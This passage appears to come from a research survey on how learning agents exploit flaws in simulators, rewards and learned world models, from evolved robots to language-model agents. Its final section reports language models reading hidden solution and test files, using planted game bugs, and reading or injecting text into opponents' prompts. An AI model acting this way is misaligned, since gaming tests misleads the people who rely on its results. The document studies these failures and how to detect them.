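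In at least four of these cases, an algorithm with no predictor found what was certainly or probably an implementation exploit. This agrees with the results from evolved circuits. The algorithms also had no information about the program's code. The Minecraft project used a model of the game, but that model only inferred which key a person had pressed between two video frames, so that the agent could learn from videos. It did not predict what would happen next.

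### Stronger exploration and human knowledge

Some of these exploits appeared only after the researchers improved the agent's exploration or gave it human knowledge. Krakovna and colleagues expect this pattern in general, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss.

In NetHack, an agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle did not discover the hallucination trick, because it first had to survive for thousands of turns and that reward did not encourage survival. Rewards based on Llama 2's preferences encouraged fighting and exploring, which kept the agent alive long enough to meet a yellow mold. Llama 2 could describe NetHack's goal and history, but it judged only the game's messages and had no information about how the scorer recognised the Oracle, so it helped the agent reach the exploit without revealing it.

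When Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. The scorer's flaw and the learning algorithm were the same in both cases, so the solution the agent found depended on what the extra reward led it to try.

In hide-and-seek, the extra exploration came from competition and a very large amount of training. Box surfing appeared after about 380 million games, or some 90 billion steps. In other runs with smaller batches of experience, hiders trained with the two smallest batch sizes never even learned to lock the ramps away.

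Rewarding exploration directly can create a new loophole. Dharna and colleagues quote the programmer Peter Whidden, whose agent for the game Pokémon Red earned a reward for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room quickly but stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. This is a rule exploit, and Whidden fixed it by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

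Human knowledge can also help keep an agent from using an exploit. In Minecraft, the agent exploited the phantom-item glitch when it started from a network trained to imitate a wide range of human play. It did not when that network was trained further on the first few minutes of games, when people make crafting tables and simple tools. The researchers suggested that this second network had a stronger tendency to craft items properly. An agent that does so can earn larger rewards for better tools, which phantom items cannot provide. Dharna and colleagues expect such an agent to abandon the glitch even if it finds it again.

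## Experiments that change the simulator or the agent

A case report usually describes one environment and one result, so readers have to infer what the behaviour depended on. Experimenters can test this directly by keeping the task the same and changing part of the implementation. If the behaviour stops working, it depended on the part they changed. This doesn't show what the agent represents or how it found the behaviour.

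### Making the simulator unreliable

Jakobi developed a method for evolving robot controllers in simulation that randomizes the simulator's implementation aspects, the features with no basis in reality. These features take new random values in every trial, and a controller's score is its average over several trials. A controller that relies on a particular value will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it scores lower on average than controllers that ignore the value. The simulator also varies the modelled interactions slightly, so only controllers that tolerate small modelling errors score well.

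The variation has to occur between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues added extra noise throughout every trial. Because the noise was always there, evolution produced controllers that used it to score well but failed badly on the real robot. Controllers can therefore come to depend on noise, as they can on other features of the implementation.

Jakobi's first test used the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. The robot had to drive down a corridor, remember whether it passed a lamp on its left or right, and turn that way at a T-junction.

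The simulator contained no T-junction. When the simulated robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program rotated it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second one. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, and a controller could have used that wall to find its way. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The program also varied the width and length of the corridor, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch. It was about 300 lines long and simulated more than 17 months of driving in four hours.

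Jakobi then loaded a typical evolved network into a real Khepera and ran 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The robot turned the right way every time, even in corridors 11 cm wide, which were narrower than the simulated minimum of 13 cm.

The second test used a camera robot that moved along an overhead frame called a gantry. The robot had to approach a white triangle rather than a white square on a black wall while lamps flashed at different frequencies. Other researchers had evolved controllers for this task on the real robot. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

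In Jakobi's simulator, a camera pixel that pointed at a black wall returned a brightness between 0 and 13, and one that pointed at a shape returned a brightness between 14 and 15. Within these ranges, the brightness varied over time in some trials, varied as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return any brightness. In real trials, the evolved controller reached the triangle 98 times out of 100 when the triangle was on the right and 97 times out of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi's body was blocking the lights.

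Neither test included a comparison with controllers evolved in the same simulator without the variation. The results show that controllers evolved in a crude simulator can work in reality, but they don't show how many would have relied on its arbitrary features without the variation. The variation also made the task harder to learn. When Jakobi used the networks and search method from the earlier gantry experiments, no reliable controller evolved.

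Stanton's *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics* later made a similar comparison, but only in simulation. It evolved controllers for four-legged robots that had to climb over a wall. In some runs, the program added random noise to the neural network's weights each time it built a robot. The finished controllers were then tested on floors where the friction changed from trial to trial, which none of them had experienced. Controllers evolved without noise performed worse on these floors, while the change had no significant effect on those evolved with noise. In the main comparison, a randomly chosen score from the group evolved with noise was higher than one from the group evolved without it about 76% of the time.

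The controllers evolved without noise had become tuned to one friction value, which is not in itself an exploit.

### Why scores in training are too high

Jakobi's method is an early form of domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, explain mathematically why a policy tends to look better in the simulators it trained on than it really is. They call this simulation optimisation bias.

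Let ξ stand for a simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, and let J(θ, ξ) be the return of policy θ in that simulator. Designers want the policy with the highest average return over all plausible parameters, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. In practice, they train on n sampled simulators and choose the policy with the highest average over that sample, Ĵₙ(θ). The argument then has four steps:

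1. Let θ* be the policy with the highest true average. On any sample, the chosen policy scores at least as high as θ*, because training picked the highest score on that sample: max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*).
2. θ* is the same policy whatever the sample contains, so its average score over many samples equals its true value: E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*).
3. Averaging the first inequality over many samples therefore gives E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ). The expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation, and the bias is the difference between the two.
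4. The chosen policy's true value cannot exceed that of θ*. On average, its score in training is therefore at least as high as its true performance.

For example, suppose a robot's floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. One gait scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, a second does the reverse, and a cautious gait scores 6 on both. The cautious gait is best, since the other two average 5. If the robot trains in a single sampled simulator, it always learns a specialised gait and scores 10, a bias of 4 over the cautious gait's true average. With two sampled simulators, half of the possible pairs contain both floors, and the robot learns the cautious gait and scores 6. The other half contain the same floor twice, and a specialised gait still scores 10. The expected best score is 8, so the bias falls to 2. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, adding simulators never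 increases the bias.

The proof assumes only that training picks the policy with the highest score, so it applies to model-free learning, planning and evolutionary search. Muratore and colleagues write that any optimisation method will exploit the simulator's imperfections, and their experiments used PPO, a model-free method. The bias can be zero, for instance if one policy is best in every simulator. An algorithm that fails to find the highest-scoring policy may also overestimate less. Not all of the bias comes from exploits. A gait that suits slippery floors is ordinary walking, even if it scores well only because the sample contained a slippery floor.

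To limit the bias, Muratore and colleagues train a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators, then train copies of it further on new sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate on the new sets, the candidate was too specialised, and they start again with more simulators.

The new method was tested on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Each policy had 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. An ordinary PPO policy, trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it failed in 38 of the 40 ball trials and all 10 pole trials. Policies trained on randomised simulators, by the new method or an existing one, succeeded in most cases.

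Muratore and colleagues also changed one parameter at a time in simulation. The ordinary policy was more sensitive than the others to the ball's mass, its friction and delays in the controls, but all the policies coped equally well with changes in a gear's size. They suggest that friction may explain the failure on the real plate, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that the ordinary policy depended on its simulator, but it does not identify which feature of the simulator was responsible for the failure.

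Domain randomisation assumes that reality lies somewhere within the range of simulators, but varying the parameters cannot add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Muratore and colleagues suspect that wear on the cart's plastic gear was one such effect. Simulators learned from data have the same problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies that almost never fell in learned simulators fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics engine.

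In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) argue that randomisation often fails when success depends on exactly how surfaces touch, as when a robot fits a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. They instead adjust the shapes of the simulated objects until the simulator reproduces one real demonstration, then reward the robot for making the same contacts in the same order. This reward discourages the robot from exploiting contacts that could not happen in reality. They report more reliable transfer to the real robot than with unconstrained reinforcement learning.

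### Memorising Atari games

Adding randomness can also reveal whether a game-playing agent responds to what happens or repeats a fixed sequence of moves. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers often compensated by running a number generator from the title screen onwards, so that the game depended on when the player pressed start. An agent that always starts at the same moment gets the same game every time, so a memorised sequence keeps working.

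Hausknecht and Stone compared two types of evolved agent on 61 games. One type had evolved in the unmodified games, and the other with a random action in 0.5% of frames. Replacing as few as 0.5% of actions with random ones sharply lowered the scores of the agents that had evolved without randomness. Randomly repeating the previous action hurt these agents just as much but had very little effect on the agents that had evolved with randomness.

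A random wait at the start changed the scores of the first type of agent in 60 of the 61 games. But it also greatly lowered the scores of the agents that had evolved with randomness, so a lower score after a random wait is weaker evidence of memorisation.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) developed the idea of repeating actions into a standard test called "sticky actions" in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. At each step, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They applied it to the Brute, an algorithm that stores every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally deviates at random. In an earlier test without added randomness, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

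The table compares the Brute with two model-free methods that choose actions from the screen. DQN uses a neural network, and Sarsa uses a simpler formula with hand-designed features. Each number is the average score in the last 100 games after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | Sarsa, no randomness | Sarsa, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
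|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

When Machado and colleagues retrained each method with sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while Sarsa lost at most 19% and DQN at most 11%. Because they retrained the methods, the table shows which ones need a deterministic game to learn. Hausknecht and Stone tested agents that had already been trained, which is better evidence that a particular behaviour depended on determinism. The Brute records where its past actions led, which is a simple model of the game, but evolutionary search produced memorising agents without such a model.

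Whether memorisation is an implementation exploit depends on the game. In River Raid, the programmers used pseudo-random numbers so that enemy movements would be less predictable and vary from one game to the next. A policy that needs identical movements therefore relies on something the intended game does not have. A single run would not look illegal, because each movement could also occur in a normal game. An observer would have to compare several runs to notice the problem.

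Other games may be deterministic by design, which makes memorising moves legal play. Memorisation can still defeat the benchmark's purpose of measuring general competence, and in that case it is a rule exploit.

Machado and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit bugs in Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Random starting positions do not prevent this, because the game is still deterministic after the start. With sticky actions, a sequence of ten inputs, each different from the one before, would run on time in only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of attempts. But a legitimate manoeuvre that needed the same precision would fail just as often, so a lower score with sticky actions does not prove that an agent was using a bug.

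### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the simulator fixed and changed the agent. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and River Raid) and paired each with a true reward that measured what the designers wanted. They then trained agents on the flawed rewards, using model-free algorithms. As they increased the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell suddenly at a certain size.

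In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the policy for the cars' average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. This is a rule exploit, since cars can ordinarily stop.

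Pan and colleagues also varied the agents' capabilities in other ways. When the policy could control a car's acceleration more finely, the flawed reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In River Raid, longer training first raised the true reward, then lowered it.

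These experiments provide evidence only about flawed rewards. Pan and colleagues did not vary or repair the simulators, so their results do not show whether more capable agents find more implementation exploits. They came across one such exploit in a version of River Raid that rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued. The paper does not report whether larger networks found this bug more often.

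### Replaying a run with one change

Repeating a single run with one thing changed is a more precise way to test what the outcome depended on. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SimuGuard, a tool for doing this with simulated robots. SimuGuard records a robot's motor commands at every physics step and can then rebuild the same scene and apply the same commands. The replay matches the original exactly, so if the researchers change one parameter and the outcome is different, the change must be the cause.

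Zhou and colleagues used the tool to investigate failures in a benchmark where robots handle household objects. In one episode, the robot placed a can in a basket, and the can flew out at 22 metres per second. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching. The median false overlap was 21.5 mm, and removing an overlap of that size in a single 4-millisecond step requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. They traced the error to a fixed threshold in the collision code.

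On five tasks with thin-walled containers, a policy called LingBot-VA failed 44 times, and 40 of the failures included a contact error. The researchers replayed those 40 episodes with a limit on how fast the engine could push the object away, and 21 became successes. Of the 19 episodes that had succeeded despite a contact error, 10 became failures under the same limit. As a check, the researchers also applied the limit to 133 episodes without a contact error, and no outcome changed. When they corrected the threshold and ran new episodes, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 in the original engine.

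This study describes policies harmed by simulator errors rather than policies that exploited them. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way. Some of the policy's successes depended on an error, because a can sometimes falls back into the basket after being ejected, but nothing suggests that the policy learned to cause this.

An evaluator could use the same method to test a suspected exploit by replaying a high-scoring run and repairing the suspected bug just before the agent uses it. The advantage over running the agent in a rewritten program is that everything before the repair stays the same.

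The timing of the change matters. When Zhou and colleagues kept the speed limit on for whole episodes, they changed the tasks themselves. LingBot-VA's success rate on one task fell from 90% to 50%, although only 2 of its 20 original episodes contained an error.

A replay uses fixed commands, so it cannot show how the agent would have reacted to the change. Running the agent again without further training would show this. Dharna and colleagues report that the hide-and-seek agents, which did keep learning, continued to find bugs after the designers had stopped them from running away.

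## Agents that use a model of their environment

Most of the exploits described so far came from algorithms that have no model of their environment, so an agent can find a bug without one. A model might still help agents find bugs or carry out longer exploits. Agents that plan with a model or train inside one can exploit either an error in the model or a real fault in the environment, and the two are easy to confuse.

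### Errors in the model and bugs in the environment

Suppose a planner in the ten-cell corridor compares collecting the coin repeatedly, for a return of 5.26, with going left twice from cell 1. The left wall may have a gap in the corridor's program, in the planner's model, in both, or in neither.

| Gap in the program | Gap in the model | Predicted return from going left | Actual return from going left | Result |
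|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7.2 | 7.2 | Planner exploits a real bug |
| No | Yes | 7.2 | 0 | Planner exploits its model's error |
| Yes | No | 0 | 7.2 | Planner collects coins and misses the bug |

In the second case, the planner gives up 5.26 and gets nothing in return. It can correct the mistake if it updates its model from experience, but a policy trained entirely inside the model never gets that experience. In the third case, the predictor makes the bug harder to find because the planner predicts no gain from pushing at a solid wall, whereas a robot that moves at random would eventually go through the gap.

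*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines such errors. Let J(π) be the actual return of policy π and Ĵ(π) the return the model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′). Coin collecting and going left form such a pair in the second and third cases. The paper proves that when policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same return.

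The theorem does not predict how often agents will exploit their models, because training might never choose either of the two policies. But training does favour policies whose performance the model overestimates, because it selects the highest score regardless of what produced it. Muratore and colleagues made the same argument about sampled simulators.

The same paper derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe up to a chosen tolerance. An experiment in *Dream-MPC* (2026) is consistent with this result. The agent planned a short way ahead and replanned at every step while swinging up a two-part pendulum. Over 30 test episodes, its predicted and actual returns differed little, which suggests it was not exploiting its model. However, the experiment covered only one task, and the returns may have been close because the model was accurate there.

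### A controller evolved inside a learned Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task. The agent had three components:

- V, for vision, compresses each screen image into 64 numbers, called z.
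- M, for memory, takes z, the latest action and its own hidden state h, and predicts a probability distribution for the next z. It also predicts whether the player dies.
- C, the controller, chooses an action by multiplying z and h by a set of 1,088 weights.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a player that moved at random and trained V and M on them. M could then stand in for the game, since it produced a next z for any action. They evolved C entirely inside this imitation with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy like the one used on Q*bert, and scored it by survival time. They then tested C in the real game.

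In early experiments, C found a way of moving that stopped M's monsters from firing at all in some runs. C could also move in a way that made fireballs disappear as they started to form. Neither effect exists in Doom. M had learned from a limited sample of random play, and C's movements led to states where M's predictions were wrong.

CMA-ES found this trick using only survival times, and C did not plan ahead. M was a predictor, but here it served as the environment, and it had no information that disappearing fireballs were a mistake. Dharna and colleagues therefore discuss the case alongside exploits of hand-written physics engines. If Doom is the intended environment and M is the implementation, the trick is an implementation exploit, though it fails in the real game.

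C had an unusual advantage in its access to h. Ha and Schmidhuber say this was essentially access to the internal memory of a game engine, which let C explore ways to manipulate that memory directly. Their explanation is plausible, but h also helps with legitimate play. In a car-racing game, a controller that received both z and h averaged 906 points, compared with 632 for one that received only z. Evolving a Doom controller without h would show how much the trick depended on it.

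To make M harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted its temperature, τ, which controls how random its predictions are. M predicts a mixture of alternatives, such as a monster firing or not firing. Setting the temperature to τ raises each alternative's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. An alternative with a 10% probability at τ = 1 has a 13% probability at τ = 1.15 and a probability of about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1. The table shows the average scores of controllers evolved at different temperatures.

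| Temperature | Score inside M | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

C needed no trick to get a nearly perfect score at τ = 0.1, because the monsters failed to fire whatever it did. It therefore had nothing to learn, and did no better than random play in the real game. At τ = 1.15, M was more difficult than Doom, and C beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820. The extra randomness made M's errors harder to rely on, much as Jakobi's random variation did in robot simulators. At τ = 1.30, M was probably becoming too difficult to learn from.

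### Policies trained in more complex learned simulators

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a much more complicated game, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The game has 206 units and lasts up to 6,000 steps. The model has only 0.66 million parameters and uses hand-written rules for some events, such as the arrival of new units.

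The policy learned with PPO in imagined games of 1,400 steps. Kieto tested it in the real game against the policy that came with the software. One of the two sides never wins against this opponent, so the results below are for the other side.

At first, the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 test games, but further training repeatedly reduced this to between 0 and 8 wins within a few updates. The reward inside the model barely reflected these drops, as its correlation with real wins was only 0.23. Kills and deaths in the real games correlated with wins at 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fighting. The model gave too much reward for safe play, and the designer's penalty for deaths made avoiding fights look even better.

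Unlike C, this policy received only the game's normal observations and none of the model's internal memory. An agent can therefore exploit a model's errors without access to the model's hidden states.

The model's errors were worst in situations the policy itself brought about. The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on the games it had learned from, but 1.79 times the real number on the final policy's games. Kieto kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, which reduced this ratio to 1.16. Kieto also removed the penalty for deaths and penalised the policy for moving far from the version that had done best in the real game.

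The final policy won 421 of 600 real games, or 70.2%. To measure how much the repaired model contributed, Kieto trained further policies with the model held fixed. They won 58.2% of games after training in the repaired model and 49.0% after training in the original. These results cover one game and one opponent. The supplied policy won all 300 of its games from the same side.

Video-prediction models used in robotics make similar errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual outcomes for four robot policies on three two-armed tasks. The baseline models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. According to a line fitted to the results, a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. A robot trained on such videos could earn reward for failed grasps. The improved model reduced the average error in the predicted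 success rate from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. World-VLA-Loop, a system it describes, therefore feeds the updated policy's behaviour back into the model, as Kieto did. Imperfect models can still be useful. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised real robots' average success rate on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%.

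### A planner that broke a physics engine

In Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a planner exploited the environment rather than its own model. The environment was HalfCheetah, a two-legged figure in the physics engine MuJoCo that should run to the right as fast as possible. The algorithm, called PETS, works as follows:

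1. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. It samples many sequences of actions, predicts their rewards, and samples again near the best ones.
3. It carries out the start of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.
4. After each trial of up to 1,000 steps, it adds the new data and retrains the networks.

PETS has many settings, such as how far ahead to plan and how quickly the networks learn. Zhang and colleagues tuned them automatically. One of their methods, population-based training, runs many copies of the agent, replaces the worst with copies of the best, and randomly changes the settings of the new copies. The tuned agents scored about ten times as much as agents whose settings experts had chosen.

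Some model-based agents learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running. The fastest runs ended in a numerical overflow. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) quote a warning from the MuJoCo simulator that an acceleration had become infinite, undefined or huge about 40 seconds into the simulation. They explain that an agent could learn to turn a stumble into a cartwheel, then chain cartwheels to build speed.

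This case probably combines both kinds of exploit. A cartwheel is an ordinary movement, so using one to earn a reward for speed is a rule exploit. But Zhang and colleagues also say the algorithm found a bug that let the figure's speed grow to infinity, which the intended physics would not permit. Any reward that depended on those speeds came from an implementation exploit. It is unclear how much of the score came from the bug, since cartwheeling was already faster than running before the simulation failed.

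The planner had no access to MuJoCo's code. Its networks learned only from recorded movements, and the tuning method used only scores. The planner also could not tell from the predictor in advance that cartwheels were valuable. In one version of population-based training, agents returned to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped. These agents reliably learned to run fast but not to roll, apparently because the method replaced any that began to stumble. They used the same planning algorithm and simulator as the agents that learned to roll, so the difference came from what they had the chance to experience.

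Recorded experience also mattered in another test. When Zhang and colleagues copied successful agents without their past data, the average score of the top five fell by 75% in the experiments that tuned the networks' training. The networks needed examples of fast movement before the planner could use them. Population-based training is an evolutionary search without a model of the environment, so the predictor alone does not explain the result.

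In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects essay about this work, Lambert points out that differences between simulators and reality prevent some of the most exploitative behaviour in robots. But an agent that works in software, such as an email or banking system, is already acting in its real environment, so an exploit that works there has real effects.

### Looking ahead with the game itself

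A planner can avoid most prediction errors by using a copy of the environment. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that does this for Nintendo games. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but the program is real. It runs each game in an emulator (software that imitates the console) and can save the game's exact state and return to it later.

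The program reads the console's 2,048 bytes of memory instead of the screen. It uses a short recording of a person playing to find the bytes whose values tend to rise during play, such as those that hold the level number or Mario's position. It then treats increases in these values as progress.

Murphy first had the program try all 256 combinations of buttons at each frame and choose the best. Mario mostly twitched in place, because a single frame rarely affects progress. The final version chooses ten frames of input at a time, about a sixth of a second. It tests around 40 candidates, following each with 40 possible futures, and carries out the candidate that leads to the best futures. The futures are between 50 and 800 frames long and are built largely from fragments of the human recording. Each choice can require simulating almost 1.3 million frames, although the program saves time by reusing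 earlier results.

In Super Mario Bros., the program made Mario bounce off one enemy and up into the feet of another. The game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. Mario had just passed the top of his jump, so he got a second bounce and reached a platform that he would otherwise have missed. This exploits the implementation, assuming the designers meant a stomp to come from above. In Tetris, the program paused just before losing and never resumed, which exploits the rules because pausing is part of the game.

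The program had a nearly perfect predictor and could read all of the game's main memory, but it had no implementation knowledge in the sense used here. It had no information about which byte held Mario's height or whether the stomp rule was a mistake. The emulator's predictions included the effects of the bug.

### What a predictor adds

The table compares the four main cases. None of the searches had a description of the code or any information that it might contain bugs.

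| Case | Predictor | Information available to the search | Source of the exploit | Works in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber, Doom | Learned, used for training | Compressed images and the model's hidden state | Error in the model | No |
| Kieto, battle game | Learned, used for training | Normal game observations | Error in the model | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Learned, used for planning | Measurements of the simulated body | Physics engine | Yes, until it overflows |
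| Murphy, Super Mario Bros. | Emulator, used for planning | All of the console's main memory | Bug in the game | Yes |

A predictor can reduce the number of real attempts an agent needs for bugs that it can reach and repeat. No study here compares the same algorithm with and without a predictor on the same bug, so the size of the reduction is unknown. A learned predictor also has to include the bug before a planner can exploit the bug, and the HalfCheetah agents first needed to experience stumbling.

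An accurate predictor can make a larger difference when the real environment allows only one attempt, because it can make some of these exploits practical. Murphy's program could let Mario die in hundreds of simulated futures, then perform a risky bounce correctly on its first attempt in the real game. A planner might also combine separate facts into an exploit it has never tried, as in Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds. However, none of these four agents is known to have found a bug that way.

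Prediction helps an agent find longer exploits only if its search can identify promising partial sequences. At Murphy's speed of half a millisecond per frame, an emulator could test the earlier ten-input sequence in five milliseconds. Random guessing would still take about 570 years on average to find it, compared with 19,000 years at six attempts a second. Access to memory could help much more. If the game stored the number of correct inputs in a byte, and the search treated increases in that byte as progress, it would need about 180 guesses, even without any information about what the byte represented.

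## Experiments with language-model agents

Murphy's program could predict its games almost perfectly but had no information that a game might contain programming mistakes. Language models get this information from large amounts of human text, including source code and discussions of bugs. They can therefore represent an environment as something people built, which is the most demanding of the three senses of a world model. This makes experiments with them the clearest test of what knowledge of the implementation adds to trial and error.

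### A bug in readable code

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in 21 text-based games so that a program could detect when a model used one. Besides the game's normal moves, they gave each model commands for exploring a mock filesystem. In the prompt, they explained the rules and told the model that these commands did not count as turns, but they did not tell it which files it was allowed to read.

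Five of the games had a bug, and the filesystem contained the faulty source code. In Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word, the program accepted shorter guesses and filled in the missing letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, the program let the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. Eleven games, including some of those with bugs, had a hidden file containing the solution. In eight two-player games, the model could read the opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

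The table shows the percentage of runs in which 12 models used each exploit at least once.

| Planted exploit | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Hidden solution file | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

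Each run consisted of three games, so the average rate of using the bug could be as low as 11.6% per game. The rates for individual models are also rough, since each model had about 25 runs in the games with bugs. Gemini used the bugs least and interfered with its opponents most, so a model's rate for one exploit is a poor predictor of its rate for another.

Using the bugs clearly exploits the implementation, because under the rules of Wordle players have to fill in the letters themselves. Reading the solution file is a less clear case, because a model with filesystem access might reasonably assume that it may read the files there. Roth and colleagues left this open on purpose, because instructions for real tasks rarely list everything that is forbidden.

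Some models used a bug without trial and error. In one published transcript, a model opened the game's code before its first guess, noticed that short guesses would leak letters and planned to use this. A model-free learner could have found the leak only by submitting a short word by chance. The transcript describes the leak as a flaw in a program, so it is much better evidence of implementation knowledge than any of the earlier cases.

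It is harder to tell how much this knowledge contributed to the average of 34.8%. A weak model could trigger some of the bugs by accident, for example by making an illegal move in Tower of Hanoi. None of the reported experiments kept the bugs in a game while withholding the source code from the model, which would have shown how often models find them by playing.

Planted bugs are also easier to find than most natural ones. The programs were small, and the researchers had put the code where the models could read it. One model's reasoning about Tower of Hanoi suggests that the code contained a comment about the bug. The results therefore show how often models use a bug they can easily see. They may find bugs much less often in a large program that nobody had prepared for them.

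### Difficulty, searching and instructions

Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder in steps, for instance by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Most of the five models they tested used exploits more often as the games got harder. This would make sense for any agent that compares its options, because an exploit is worth more when honest play is likely to fail.

Another experiment varied how hard it was to find the solution file in Wordle. The levels ranged from giving the file's location in the prompt to encrypting the file and making the model find both it and the key among many others. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, used the file in every run when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it. The other three used it less as it became harder to find. Knowing that computers store answers in files was evidently not enough to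 make every model search for one.

In another test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often won and lost several games before they first used the solution file, so they still had to explore despite their knowledge of software. After one success with the file, they almost always used it again, with no change to their weights, whereas the coin-collecting robot in the corridor needed two successes.

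Telling the models to follow the rules, or explicitly forbidding exploits, reduced exploit rates but not to zero. Pressure had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used exploits less when the prompt raised the stakes of losing.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the same idea to 89 realistic computing tasks and newer models. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder and varied the warning in the prompt. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the solution or the tests in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a warning about a possible information leak reduced it to 5.7%. The model never opened them when the prompt specifically ruled out reading solutions and tests.

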